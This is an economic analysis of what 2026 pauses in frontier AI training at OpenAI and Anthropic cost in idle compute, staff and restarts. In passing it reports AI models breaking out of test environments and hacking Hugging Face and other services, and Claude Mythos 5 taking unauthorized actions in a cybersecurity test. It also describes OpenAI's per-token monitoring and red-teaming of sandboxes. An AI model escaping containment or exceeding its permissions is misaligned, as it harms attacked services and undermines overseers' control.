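B200 rental prices rose steeply through the autumn, then fell part of the way back. OpenAI turned customers away while prices were still rising, and the brokers made their comments after prices had started to fall. In early December a B200 still cost considerably more to rent than in September, so the market had weakened but not collapsed.

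McKay notes that the indexes draw mostly on smaller specialist clouds and provide little information about the largest cloud companies, which have far more capacity. McKay also cites separate reporting by The Information that prices for multi-year contracts had fallen considerably.

Part of the new supply came from a US rule in November that restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Finn Puklowski, who runs the cloud company General Compute, guessed that the rule might return 1 gigawatt to the market, which he thought was a lot but too little to cause an extreme glut. If OpenAI had stopped one run at the end of 2025 and sublet the machines, it would have added a tenth to a third of that amount. If it had stopped all R&D, it would have released almost the full gigawatt, and other developers might have been pausing at the same time.

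The halt to Pro sign-ups shows that customers wanted more than OpenAI could supply. But it is weaker evidence for the sunk-cost view than it appears, because OpenAI may have been turning away people who would have cost more to serve than they paid. A chip that rents for $6.53 an hour costs about $4,800 a month, as much as 24 Pro subscribers pay, and some subscribers use the service very heavily.

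OpenAI had also confirmed by then that it had paused some training runs. Its refusal of new customers is a little odd if it could have moved those machines to them within days. Perhaps the paused runs were small, other research had already taken their place, or the machines weren't suitable. OpenAI hasn't said, but the episode is a reason to doubt that every paused chip goes straight to a waiting customer.

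### Stopping and restarting

Large training runs stop often, and developers have become good at restarting them. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 H100s. The cluster still spent more than 90% of that time on useful training, so the average interruption lost less than 17 minutes, or about $11,000 at $2.35 per chip-hour. ByteDance's engineers reported in 2024 that their MegaScale training system recovered more than 100 times during a run of several weeks on over 10,000 GPUs. After restarting from a checkpoint, the system usually regained its earlier progress within 15 minutes.

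Less well-run clusters lose more time to failures. SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, a tool for comparing cloud providers, models a cluster of 5,184 GPUs. Under its assumptions for a top provider, a failure occurs every 4.8 hours and wastes about 37 minutes, or 12.9% of the cluster's time. With a less reliable provider, failures occur every 2.9 hours and waste 28%. The loss depends heavily on whether spare machines are available. The best providers keep 2% to 6% of their servers ready to replace broken ones. Without a spare, the job may wait hours or days for a repair.

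When a training run crashes, it loses on average half a checkpoint interval of work, so a run that saves every 30 minutes loses about 15 minutes. A planned pause loses almost none if the run saves a final checkpoint first.

Restarting after several weeks is a bigger job. Engineers have to take the machines back from whoever has been using them and test them together, because one faulty chip or cable can stall the whole run. If some machines are no longer available, the engineers have to divide the model differently across the rest. They also have to take some care when switching the job back on. Meta found that a site's power demand can suddenly change by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of GPUs start or stop together. The developers that paused in 2026 have not published what restarting cost them.

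The 50,000 Vera Rubin accelerators priced earlier cost about $5 million a day when idle. If reloading a checkpoint takes two hours, the restart costs $0.4 million. If testing keeps the whole cluster out of use for three days, it costs $15 million, which adds $1.1 million a day to a 14-day pause and $0.25 million a day to a 60-day one. The developer can reduce that cost by testing some machines while the others continue their temporary work.

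A developer that uses its paused cluster to serve customers or rents it out recovers more money during the pause, but takes longer to resume training because it must first free the machines. If it leaves the cluster idle, it can resume as soon as the safeguards are ready.

### What idle staff cost

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $18.5 million a day, according to its prospectus (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That averages $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.3 million a year, which implies about 5,300 employees. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $107 million a day, nearly six times as much.

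OpenAI has published nothing as detailed. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, across a workforce of roughly 4,000. That comes to about $16 million a day, not counting salaries, and the company has probably grown since.

Anthropic's average pay is so high that it presumably includes a lot of shares. Accountants normally value shares when a company grants them and spread the expense over the years an employee must stay to earn them, so the charge continues through a pause. It uses no cash, because existing shareholders bear the expense by owning a smaller part of the company. Share pay therefore belongs in the economic cost of a pause, but a developer worried about running out of cash in a given month can leave it out.

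Staff are paid the same during a pause, but the company loses the work they would have done. If an engineer spends two weeks fixing a data pipeline that needed fixing anyway, their pay isn't wasted, even if training would have come first. If someone has nothing useful to do, the company loses their full pay. If their temporary work is worth less than their usual work, it loses the difference. Pay for staff who build safeguards that the company needs before it can resume is a real expense, but it should be counted as a cost of the safeguards, not of idle staff.

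Suppose 400 people work on a run when it stops, each costing Anthropic's average of about $3,500 a day. Together they cost $1.4 million a day. Half of them move to work just as valuable as what they were doing, as some of Anthropic's staff may have done when the company moved people to safety work in 2026. Another 120 find work worth half their pay, and 80 have nothing useful to do:

- 200 people × $0 = $0
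- 120 people × $1,750 = $210,000
- 80 people × $3,500 = $280,000

The idle-staff cost (*W* in the earlier formula) is $490,000 a day, or $6.9 million over 14 days. Counting the training staff's full pay would raise the 14-day total to $19.6 million, and counting the whole company's would raise it to $259 million. People who train frontier models probably earn more than the average employee, but even at three times the average, *W* would be about $1.5 million a day.

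The value of reassigned work can also be double counted if it is credited against both machines and staff. Suppose ten researchers, who are paid a total of $35,000 a day, run an experiment on paused machines that cost $100,000 a day. If each day's results are worth $100,000, they offset that much of the combined $135,000 and leave $35,000 uncovered. Subtracting the full $100,000 from the cost of the machines and then also treating the researchers' pay as covered would count the same results twice.

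## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses of 2026 show

OpenAI stopped part of its frontier training twice in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days from late September. In November, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies kept their products on sale throughout. Neither has said how many machines stopped, so the three pauses are better evidence of how long a pause lasts and what work replaces the training than of what a pause costs.

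### OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. The "two-week pause" in the headlines was one of several steps OpenAI took in response.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research-cluster jobs that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (RL) on the latest models it intended to release, while engineers strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended monitoring to more jobs. OpenAI also held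 back its largest planned RL run, which had not started when the company disclosed the pause on August 18.

OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra, the model it thought might have reached its Critical threshold. Some Astra training and evaluation already met the company's strictest security requirements, but a "significant number" of other jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

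Smaller-scale training, evaluations, other research and work on products continued. The two-week RL pause was over by August 18, and Astra was not held back for long. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* ran the day after OpenAI announced the model, and customers were using it by September.

Multiplying a single share of capacity by 14 days would therefore miss much of what happened. Each group of jobs stopped for its own length of time, so the gross idle cost is a sum:

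**gross idle cost = C × (s<sub>1</sub>T<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>T<sub>2</sub> + s<sub>3</sub>T<sub>3</sub> + …)**

As before, *C* is the daily carrying cost of all the developer's capacity. Each *s* is the share of that capacity that one group of jobs would have used, and each *T* is the number of days that group waited. Suppose the RL pause stopped 8% of OpenAI's capacity for 14 days, the largest run, which would have used 6%, waited 40 days, and the Astra jobs, which would have used 4%, waited 20 days. The total is 1.12 + 2.40 + 0.80, or 4.32 days of *C*, nearly four times the figure for the RL pause alone.

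The shares and the last two waiting times are invented. The middle term is the most doubtful, because postponing a run may leave no machines idle. Without that term, the total is 1.92 days.

OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". That includes the engineers' work and the new environments as well as any loss from idle machines, so it doesn't show what the idle capital alone cost. Forlini reports outside experts' estimate that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the hack cost $4 million to $15 million, but that figure doesn't cover the machines that stopped.

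### The monitoring that outlasted the pause

Some of the cost continued after training resumed. The detectors in OpenAI's new monitoring system inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

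OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% extra computing applies only to the inference being monitored, and the figure varies a lot between jobs. The increase for a whole training run is smaller, because pretraining involves almost no inference and, in RL, the computing that adjusts the weights is separate from the computing that generates the attempts. If 80% of an RL run's computing goes into generating attempts, monitoring adds 16% to the run. On a cluster of fixed size, a 60-day run would then take nearly 70 days.

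Stopping that run for two weeks would waste 14 days of the cluster's time if the machines did nothing else. Monitoring would use the same amount of computing after 88 days of training, so a developer that trains all year could use about four times as much computing on permanent monitoring as it would waste in one two-week pause. Monitoring doesn't leave capital idle, but a company deciding whether it can afford its safety policy has to pay for both.

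The monitoring can also cause short pauses. When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Operators can rarely find other work for a large cluster in an afternoon, so almost all the money spent on the cluster during such a stop would be wasted. The total could still be small, since a six-hour stop every week would take up 3.6% of a cluster's time, less than hardware failures take up at some providers.

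### Eleven days in September

On September 20, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got outside its training environment. Training resumed on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company restarted RL training and internal use of its most advanced models. Engineers who had been relying on those models for their own work presumably had to use weaker ones for 11 days, a cost that an estimate based on chips would miss. An estimate of idle-staff costs could easily overlook it too, because the slowdown would be small and spread across a whole department. If 2,000 people each got 5% less done, the company would lose as much work as if 100 of them had stayed at home.

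The ban on evaluation also made it harder to find other uses for the machines, because OpenAI could not safely test its most capable models until it had somewhere secure to run them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building offline environments and then using the company's strongest models to attack them, which it calls "high-compute red-teaming". Some of the paused machines may have done that work. Probably few of the others were serving customers, since OpenAI limited new Pro subscriptions that month.

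OpenAI chose not to resume one of the runs it had stopped. The computing lost with an abandoned run can be worth more than the computing lost while a cluster is idle. If a run had used a cluster for 20 days before it stopped, and a quarter of the work was still useful, the company would lose 15 days of the cluster's time, compared with 11 days if the cluster sat completely idle from September 20 to October 1.

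The length of this pause is easy to misjudge from news reports. OpenAI published its account of the new safeguards on October 23, and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart the next day, more than three weeks after training had resumed. Anyone who took October 23 as the end of the pause would have counted 33 days and estimated a gross idle cost three times too high.

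Revenue lost to a delayed release is also separate from the cost of idle capital. On September 28, while training was stopped, OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that this version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI would have lost any revenue from that decision even if every cluster had been running.

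Two months later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a "real competitive cost" in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. This belongs to the lost-time view, since a company can fall behind its rivals while all its machines are busy. Altman and Brockman were also proposing shared safety standards for the industry, and the case for them is stronger if acting alone puts a company at a disadvantage. Their description is reasonable evidence that OpenAI's leaders felt they had lost ground, but it doesn't help estimate how much.

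### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

Anthropic disclosed its delay on November 30, in Dario Amodei's second essay on slowing AI development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei explains that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. No incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

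The delay could be much longer than the six weeks in the headlines. Anthropic will be six weeks late if it had planned to start on November 20 and starts on January 1, but 12 weeks late if it had planned to start on November 2 and starts on January 25. It may start even later. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

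Anthropic postponed a run that had not begun, which is usually cheaper than interrupting one. Amodei still called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he added in a footnote, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), that Anthropic had not paused its smaller-scale research and development and expected this work to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

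Anthropic said it would also use the time to fix security flaws, set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, clean its pretraining data and RL environments, and replace outside software with its own. Some of this could occupy the machines that would otherwise have been pretraining. For example, models can do much of the checking of a huge collection of text, and engineers may have to take machines out of service to build a restricted cluster. The company hasn't said how much computing any of these jobs needs.

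Anthropic has been more specific about staff. In recent months it had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment and security work indefinitely, and was now moving more than 100 others. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, says they came from the teams responsible for RL, pretraining and inference. Constantin adds that they included several of the company's most senior capabilities leads.

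Going by the headcount its prospectus implies, a hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's workforce, but the company would probably miss these people more than most. They aren't idle, but the company loses the progress they would have made on the next model. Their new jobs may well last beyond January, so it would be wrong to attribute all of that loss to a six-week pause, and most of it may have little to do with the delay.

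Anthropic restricted its models in other ways too. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers (programs that detect harmful requests), and this delayed some launches. It also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it did more testing. These decisions may have cost it revenue or slowed its researchers, but they didn't require any training cluster to stop.

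### How much time Anthropic lost

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that postponing one pretraining run slows a company much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median delay to dangerous AI capabilities of two to three days, based on the group's model, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company can continue its research and improve its methods before the run begins.

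Lifland and Amodei could both be right, because they are measuring different delays. Customers may have to wait several extra weeks for Anthropic's next model, and a rival could win some of them over in that time. But if research continues at nearly its normal speed, the model may be better when it arrives, and a year or two later the company may be only days behind where it would have been without the pause. The delay in release matters more for next year's revenue. Lifland was interested in the longer-term delay, because it determines how much extra time a pause gives for safety.

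Anthropic's lead also depended on how much OpenAI slowed down. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley estimated that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. OpenAI's two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September add up to 25 days, compared with at least 42 for Anthropic. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's largest RL run waited longer and Anthropic's research never stopped. Still, if OpenAI had already lost most of a month, a similar delay would have reduced Anthropic's lead by less than if OpenAI had kept going.

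Another of Anthropic's measures shows that a company can lose time without leaving machines idle. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as an experiment. Lifland's group estimates that keeping the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by a median of two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by four. On those estimates, the rule would slow Anthropic more than postponing a pretraining run for six weeks, even though it stops no training run.

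### The doubt about a natural gap

Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway, so it could describe an ordinary gap in its schedule as a safety measure.

The timing makes this plausible. Developers don't pretrain their largest models continuously, and a cluster that has just finished pretraining can switch to RL or experiments. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so it was between releases when the new run was due. It was also waiting for some of the capacity it had rented from SpaceXAI, which expected to finish delivery in December. Nothing public connects that capacity to the delayed run, but a developer might reasonably prefer to wait for its new machines before starting a very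 large run.

Other commenters thought Anthropic was unlikely to have faked the delay. One said that doing so would sacrifice its reputation for very little, and another expected that an employee would expose it. A fake delay would also have been legally risky, because Anthropic's shares had begun trading less than two weeks before the essay appeared, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about its plans. These are good reasons to believe that Anthropic had planned to start in November and chose not to.

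The pauses are weaker evidence of whether Anthropic's decision to postpone its run cost much. Large projects often run late, and this run might have started late for reasons unrelated to safety. The delay caused by the safety decision is the announced delay minus any delay that would have happened anyway. If the data or machines would not have been ready until four weeks after the planned date, a six-week postponement for safety adds only two weeks. Even Anthropic may not know how much delay its decision added, because nobody finds every problem with a run before trying to start it.

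Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a related worry about Amodei's claim that Anthropic often gives up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, or circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see. A delay to improve the security of model weights could be partly a sacrifice and partly forced by circumstances, since a company that expects thieves to target its next model has a commercial reason to protect it before training begins.

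A genuine delay could also cost little. Suppose Anthropic had planned to start pretraining on a cluster in late November, but instead used it for six weeks of RL on an existing model that it would otherwise have done in January. The pretraining run would start six weeks late, but the cluster would be busy throughout, and the company would lose only the difference in value between doing the pretraining first and doing the RL first. Given how much other research Anthropic kept going, this seems more likely than either an idle data centre or a fake pause. The evidence is indirect, though, and would be weaker if the company had reserved a new cluster specifically for the run.

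### What no company has disclosed

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed how much capacity its pauses left idle, what that capacity cost, what replacement work was worth, or what it cost to restart. In their statements about cost, the companies mention engineering, delays and competition. They may have omitted a dollar figure for idle machines because these were a minor problem, or because they didn't want to tell rivals how large their training runs are.

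The missing figures, which are the share of capacity stopped and the share of its cost recovered through other work, matter more than the length of a pause. If a 14-day pause stops 5% of a company's capacity and other work recovers 80% of the cost of that capacity, the company loses 0.14 days of its total carrying cost. If the pause stops half the capacity and the machines sit idle, the company loses seven days of that cost, or 50 times as much. The company could accurately describe either one as a two-week pause in frontier training.

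Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing. It gives a snapshot of all three from inside Anthropic, which plans to have independent evaluators working at the company monitor measures like these. One snapshot can't show what a pause changed, but if Anthropic published its allocation just before the delay and again in the middle of it, outsiders could see how much computing had moved away from pretraining and where it had gone.

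Anthropic's quarterly accounts will be less useful. Total computing expense could look normal during a pause because the rent doesn't change. If Anthropic moved the machines to serving customers, some of the expense should move from research to cost of revenue. But that cost was already rising as the number of customers grew, so six weeks of extra capacity would be hard to pick out.

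## The daily cost at 2025 and 2026 spending levels

Leaving a one-gigawatt site idle costs its owner about $27 million a day at 2026 prices, or $297 million over 11 days and $1.13 billion over 42. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped only part of their capacity in 2026 and probably found other work for some of it, so each of their pauses probably cost less. A reasonable guess is that idle machines cost $60 million to $150 million per pause, but the true figures could be ten times lower or higher.

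The net daily cost of a pause is *s* × *C* × (1 − *v*) + *W* + *R*/*T*, where *v* is the share of the carrying cost that other work recovers and *T* is the length of the pause in days. Three cases show how large this cost can get. The table gives the other inputs.

| Input | 2025 cluster | 2026 gigawatt site | One developer's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | 100,000 H100s | 1 gigawatt of servers | All of Anthropic's computing except serving customers |
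| Carrying cost per day (*s* × *C*) | $4.4 million | $27.0 million | $78 million |
| Staff affected | 200 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Idle staff per day (*W*) | $0.25 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Restart (*R*) | $4.4 million | $27.0 million | $78 million |

The staff numbers are guesses. Each person costs $3,500 a day, which is Anthropic's average, and the developer loses 35% of that, as in the earlier example of 400 people. Restarting keeps the stopped machines out of use for one more day after the pause, which is longer than reloading a checkpoint takes but shorter than a thorough three-day test.

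### A cluster of 2025

The world's largest AI data centre had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The record reached 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 that June. A cluster of 50,000 to 100,000 H100s was therefore large in 2025 but no longer exceptional.

The least certain input is the price of the hardware. This case uses $50,000 per accelerator, a guess between Dean Lee's $35,000 and the roughly $70,000 it becomes if Lee's figure covers only the chip. Each H100 also needs about 1.4 kilowatts of server power, including its share of the network, and so takes up about $19,600 of buildings and electrical equipment at Epoch AI's price of $14 billion per gigawatt. With an 8% cost of capital, a five-year life for the hardware and 15 years for the rest, one H100 costs its owner, per day:

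- $34.30 for the hardware
- $6.30 for the buildings and electrical equipment
- $1.10 for the power it still uses or reserves when idle
- $1.90 for upkeep

The idle capital cost is $43.60 a day per accelerator, or $4.4 million a day for 100,000 accelerators. The daily total would be $3.3 million if hardware cost $35,000 per accelerator, and $5.8 million if it cost $70,000.

| Carrying cost recovered by other work | Per day, in a 14-day pause | 11 days | 14 days | 42 days | Six months |
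|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.0 million | $56 million | $70 million | $200 million | $851 million |
| Half | $2.8 million | $31 million | $39 million | $107 million | $450 million |
| All | $0.6 million | $7 million | $8 million | $15 million | $50 million |

A cluster of 50,000 chips, with half the staff, costs half as much. Its carrying cost of $2.2 million a day is about 50% to 70% more than Lee's estimate for a cluster that size, mainly because Lee left out financing, buildings and upkeep.

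### A gigawatt site of 2026

The illustrative site, which costs $31.6 million a day, would waste about $350 million in 11 days and $1.3 billion in 42 if it sat completely idle. Epoch AI's construction costs, with the same 8% cost of capital, give $27.0 million a day. Epoch AI's own model of yearly costs, minus the electricity a pause saves, gives $22.4 million a day, or $246 million over 11 days and $941 million over 42.

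Wccftech reports that Foxconn expects hardware depreciation on the newest Nvidia systems to be six times the yearly power bill of $1.3 billion. That is $7.8 billion a year, or $21.4 million a day. Over the life of the site, the owner has on average about half of the $47 billion purchase price tied up, and 8% on that half adds $5.2 million a day. The total of $26.5 million, before power and upkeep, is close to the $26.9 million from the annuity formula for the same site.

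Adding staff and the restart to the $27.0 million gives these totals:

| Carrying cost recovered by other work | Per day, in a 14-day pause | 11 days | 14 days | 42 days | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $29.4 million | $330 million | $412 million | $1.18 billion | $5.03 billion |
| Half | $15.9 million | $181 million | $223 million | $615 million | $2.58 billion |
| All | $2.4 million | $33 million | $34 million | $48 million | $118 million |

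Even if other work covers the whole carrying cost, a two-week pause still costs $27 million for the restart and $7 million for idle staff, or $34 million in total.

Sites of this size exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing power in November. The site had overtaken SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in September at an estimated 946 megawatts. The table applies $27.0 million per gigawatt to the leading sites and the largest planned site.

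| Site | Server power | Idle cost per day | Idle cost over 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 MW | $28.0 million | $1.18 billion |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 946 MW | $25.5 million | $1.07 billion |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 MW | $22.2 million | $0.93 billion |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft), as planned for 2028 | 2,263 MW | $61.1 million | $2.57 billion |

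Epoch AI estimates each site's power from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2 could therefore plausibly have 680 to 1,320 megawatts, which would put its idle cost between $18 million and $36 million a day. The table also uses the price of new Nvidia machines for every site, but New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, which probably cost less.

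Epoch AI also warns that operators can divide a site among several jobs or customers. Pausing a single run might therefore leave most of Colossus 2 working. However, Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the largest run could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s within two years, about 1.8 times what it expected Colossus 2 to hold in 2026. At the same cost per unit of computing, leaving such a run's machines idle would waste around $45 million a day, although newer chips should do the same work for less.

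### All of one developer's research computing

A pause could in principle stop all of a developer's computing except what serves its customers. None of the pauses in 2026 went nearly that far, so this case is an upper limit.

The best figures come from Anthropic's accounts. The company spent $107 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In the first half of the year, 73% of such spending went to research and other uses besides serving customers. If that share held in the third quarter, those uses cost $78 million a day, most of it rent.

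| Carrying cost recovered by other work | Per day, in a 14-day pause | 11 days | 14 days | 42 days | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $86 million | $964 million | $1.21 billion | $3.46 billion | $14.7 billion |
| Half | $47 million | $535 million | $659 million | $1.82 billion | $7.63 billion |
| All | $8 million | $106 million | $113 million | $183 million | $533 million |

The top right figure is implausibly high, because in six months Anthropic could let its short-term rentals lapse, give notice to SpaceXAI and move many customers onto the freed machines. It could do much less in 11 days, so the top row is more realistic for a short pause. The sums would be larger in 2027, because Anthropic has promised its suppliers more. At the upper limit of $142 million a day for the year starting October 2026, a 42-day halt with the machines doing no other work would cost about $6 billion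 in rent alone.

OpenAI's research computing was probably cheaper. The company ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity and used about half for research and development. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that this capacity has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, so it would have reached around 3 gigawatts by early August 2026. Renting half of that at the earlier example's rate of $33.5 million per gigawatt per day would cost about $50 million a day.

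The same article values OpenAI's computing at "over $15 billion" in late 2025. At $30 billion per gigawatt, $15 billion would buy hardware for only half a gigawatt, which is hard to reconcile with 1.9 gigawatts unless the true value is far above $15 billion. The growth rate is probably more reliable than the valuation.

### Comparing the results with rents

If the carrying cost is about right, rents should be somewhat higher, because a landlord has to cover the same costs plus full electricity and some profit. H100 rents are indeed higher. The 2025 cluster costs its owner $1.81 per chip per hour when idle and about $1.87 when running. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that smaller cloud companies were renting out H100s at $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The $2.74 rent is 47% above the cluster's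 running cost.

A year earlier, H100s rented for about $1.70 on one-year contracts, slightly less than that running cost. The assumed $50,000 may therefore be slightly too high, or some rental companies may not have been covering their costs in 2025.

Rental prices are further from the owner's cost for newer chips. A gigawatt site holds about 480,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so $27.0 million a day works out to $2.34 per chip per hour for the owner. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) lists median hourly rents for the closely related B300 in early November of $5.02 for reserved capacity, more than twice the owner's cost, and $9.32 on demand.

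Several things could explain the gap. Advertised prices mostly apply to small orders, and Sarı's index leaves out the privately negotiated contracts that a developer would use to rent a whole site. GB300s may cost more than the $30 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI allows for hardware. The index is also a rough measure, because advertised H200 prices range from $2.09 an hour at one provider to $13.78 at another. But some of the gap is probably real profit from the shortage of autumn 2026.

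At the reserved price, a gigawatt of these chips would rent for $58 million a day. The $31 million above the owner's carrying cost is profit the owner could have made by renting out the site, so it isn't part of the cost of idling. Because the rent would exceed the carrying cost, an owner with willing tenants might lose nothing from a pause.

A paused developer can't promise its machines for long, so the price of interruptible capacity is a better guide to what it could earn by renting them out. Sarı found that providers charged about 46% less for the latest chips when they could take them back at short notice. That discount would lower the on-demand B300 price to $5.06 an hour. At that price, an owner would cover its whole carrying cost by keeping 47% of its chips rented. That looks easy for a few thousand chips but very hard for 480,000, because putting that many on the market at once would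 push the price down.

The outcome also depends on whether the developer rents its machines out or serves its own customers. Phillips shows that rental prices rose during 2026 while the price developers charge per token fell sharply. Renting machines out therefore became more lucrative, while serving customers became less so, at least per token.

### Estimates for the pauses of 2026

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after two incidents that emerged in late July. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it would not need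 to pause if it followed its own safeguards.

The estimates below come from multiplying assumptions together, because no figures from the companies are available. Where a cell has three figures, they are the low, middle and high assumptions.

| Pause | Total capacity cost per day (*C*) | Share stopped (*s*) | Days | Cost recovered (*v*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | $43, $81, $100 million | 5%, 10%, 20% | 14 | 80%, 50%, 0% |
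| OpenAI, September | $43, $81, $100 million | 10%, 25%, 50% | 11 | 80%, 50%, 0% |
| Anthropic, summer | $107 million | 5%, 10%, 20% | 21, 28, 42 | 80%, 50%, 0% |
| Anthropic, pretraining delay | $107, $150, $194 million | 5%, 10%, 20% | 42 | 90%, 80%, 0% |

OpenAI's low figure for *C* is the cost of 1.9 gigawatts at the rate in Epoch AI's model. The middle figure is for 3 gigawatts at $27.0 million per gigawatt, and the high figure is for 3 gigawatts at the example rent. Anthropic's figures are based on its third-quarter spending and, for the delay, on the average of $194 million a day it has committed to pay over the following year. The shares of 5% to 20% are what one frontier run probably uses. The shares for OpenAI's September pause are higher because it also stopped evaluations and tool use for the company's most capable models.

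| Pause | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | $6 million | $57 million | $280 million |
| OpenAI, September | $9 million | $111 million | $550 million |
| Anthropic, summer | $22 million | $150 million | $899 million |
| Anthropic, pretraining delay | $22 million | $126 million | $1.63 billion |

The low and high estimates assume that every input was favourable or that every input was unfavourable, so the truth is more likely to be near the middle. The high figure for the pretraining delay looks especially unlikely, because it assumes that a fifth of Anthropic's capacity sat idle for six weeks while the company's other research continued. That figure would double if the delay turned out to last 12 weeks.

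The estimate for OpenAI's summer pause covers only the two weeks without reinforcement learning. The postponed run and the Astra jobs would add 3.2 days of *C*, or $259 million at the middle figure before any recovery, using the invented shares and waiting times from the earlier example. Most of that comes from the postponed run, which may have left no machines idle.

These sums cover only machines. Including idle staff at $0.5 million a day, and a day to restart any interrupted training, would add $15 million to $26 million to each middle estimate. Nolan reports that Anthropic had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Their pay, about $0.5 million a day, is a cost of the safeguards that the company would have owed even without a pause.

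### Which input matters most

OpenAI's summer pause cost $72 million under the middle assumptions, counting staff and a one-day restart. The table shows how that estimate changes when one input changes at a time.

| Input | From | To | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity stopped | 5% | 50% | $39 million to $331 million |
| Length of the pause | 11 days | 42 days | $58 million to $199 million |
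| Share of cost recovered | 100% | 0% | $15 million to $129 million |
| Developer's total capacity | 1.9 GW | 4.2 GW | $48 million to $98 million |
| Useful life of hardware | 6 years | 3 years | $65 million to $99 million |
| Restart | 2 hours | 3 days | $64 million to $88 million |
| Idle staff | None | $1.5 million a day | $65 million to $86 million |
| Cost of capital | 6% | 15% | $68 million to $86 million |

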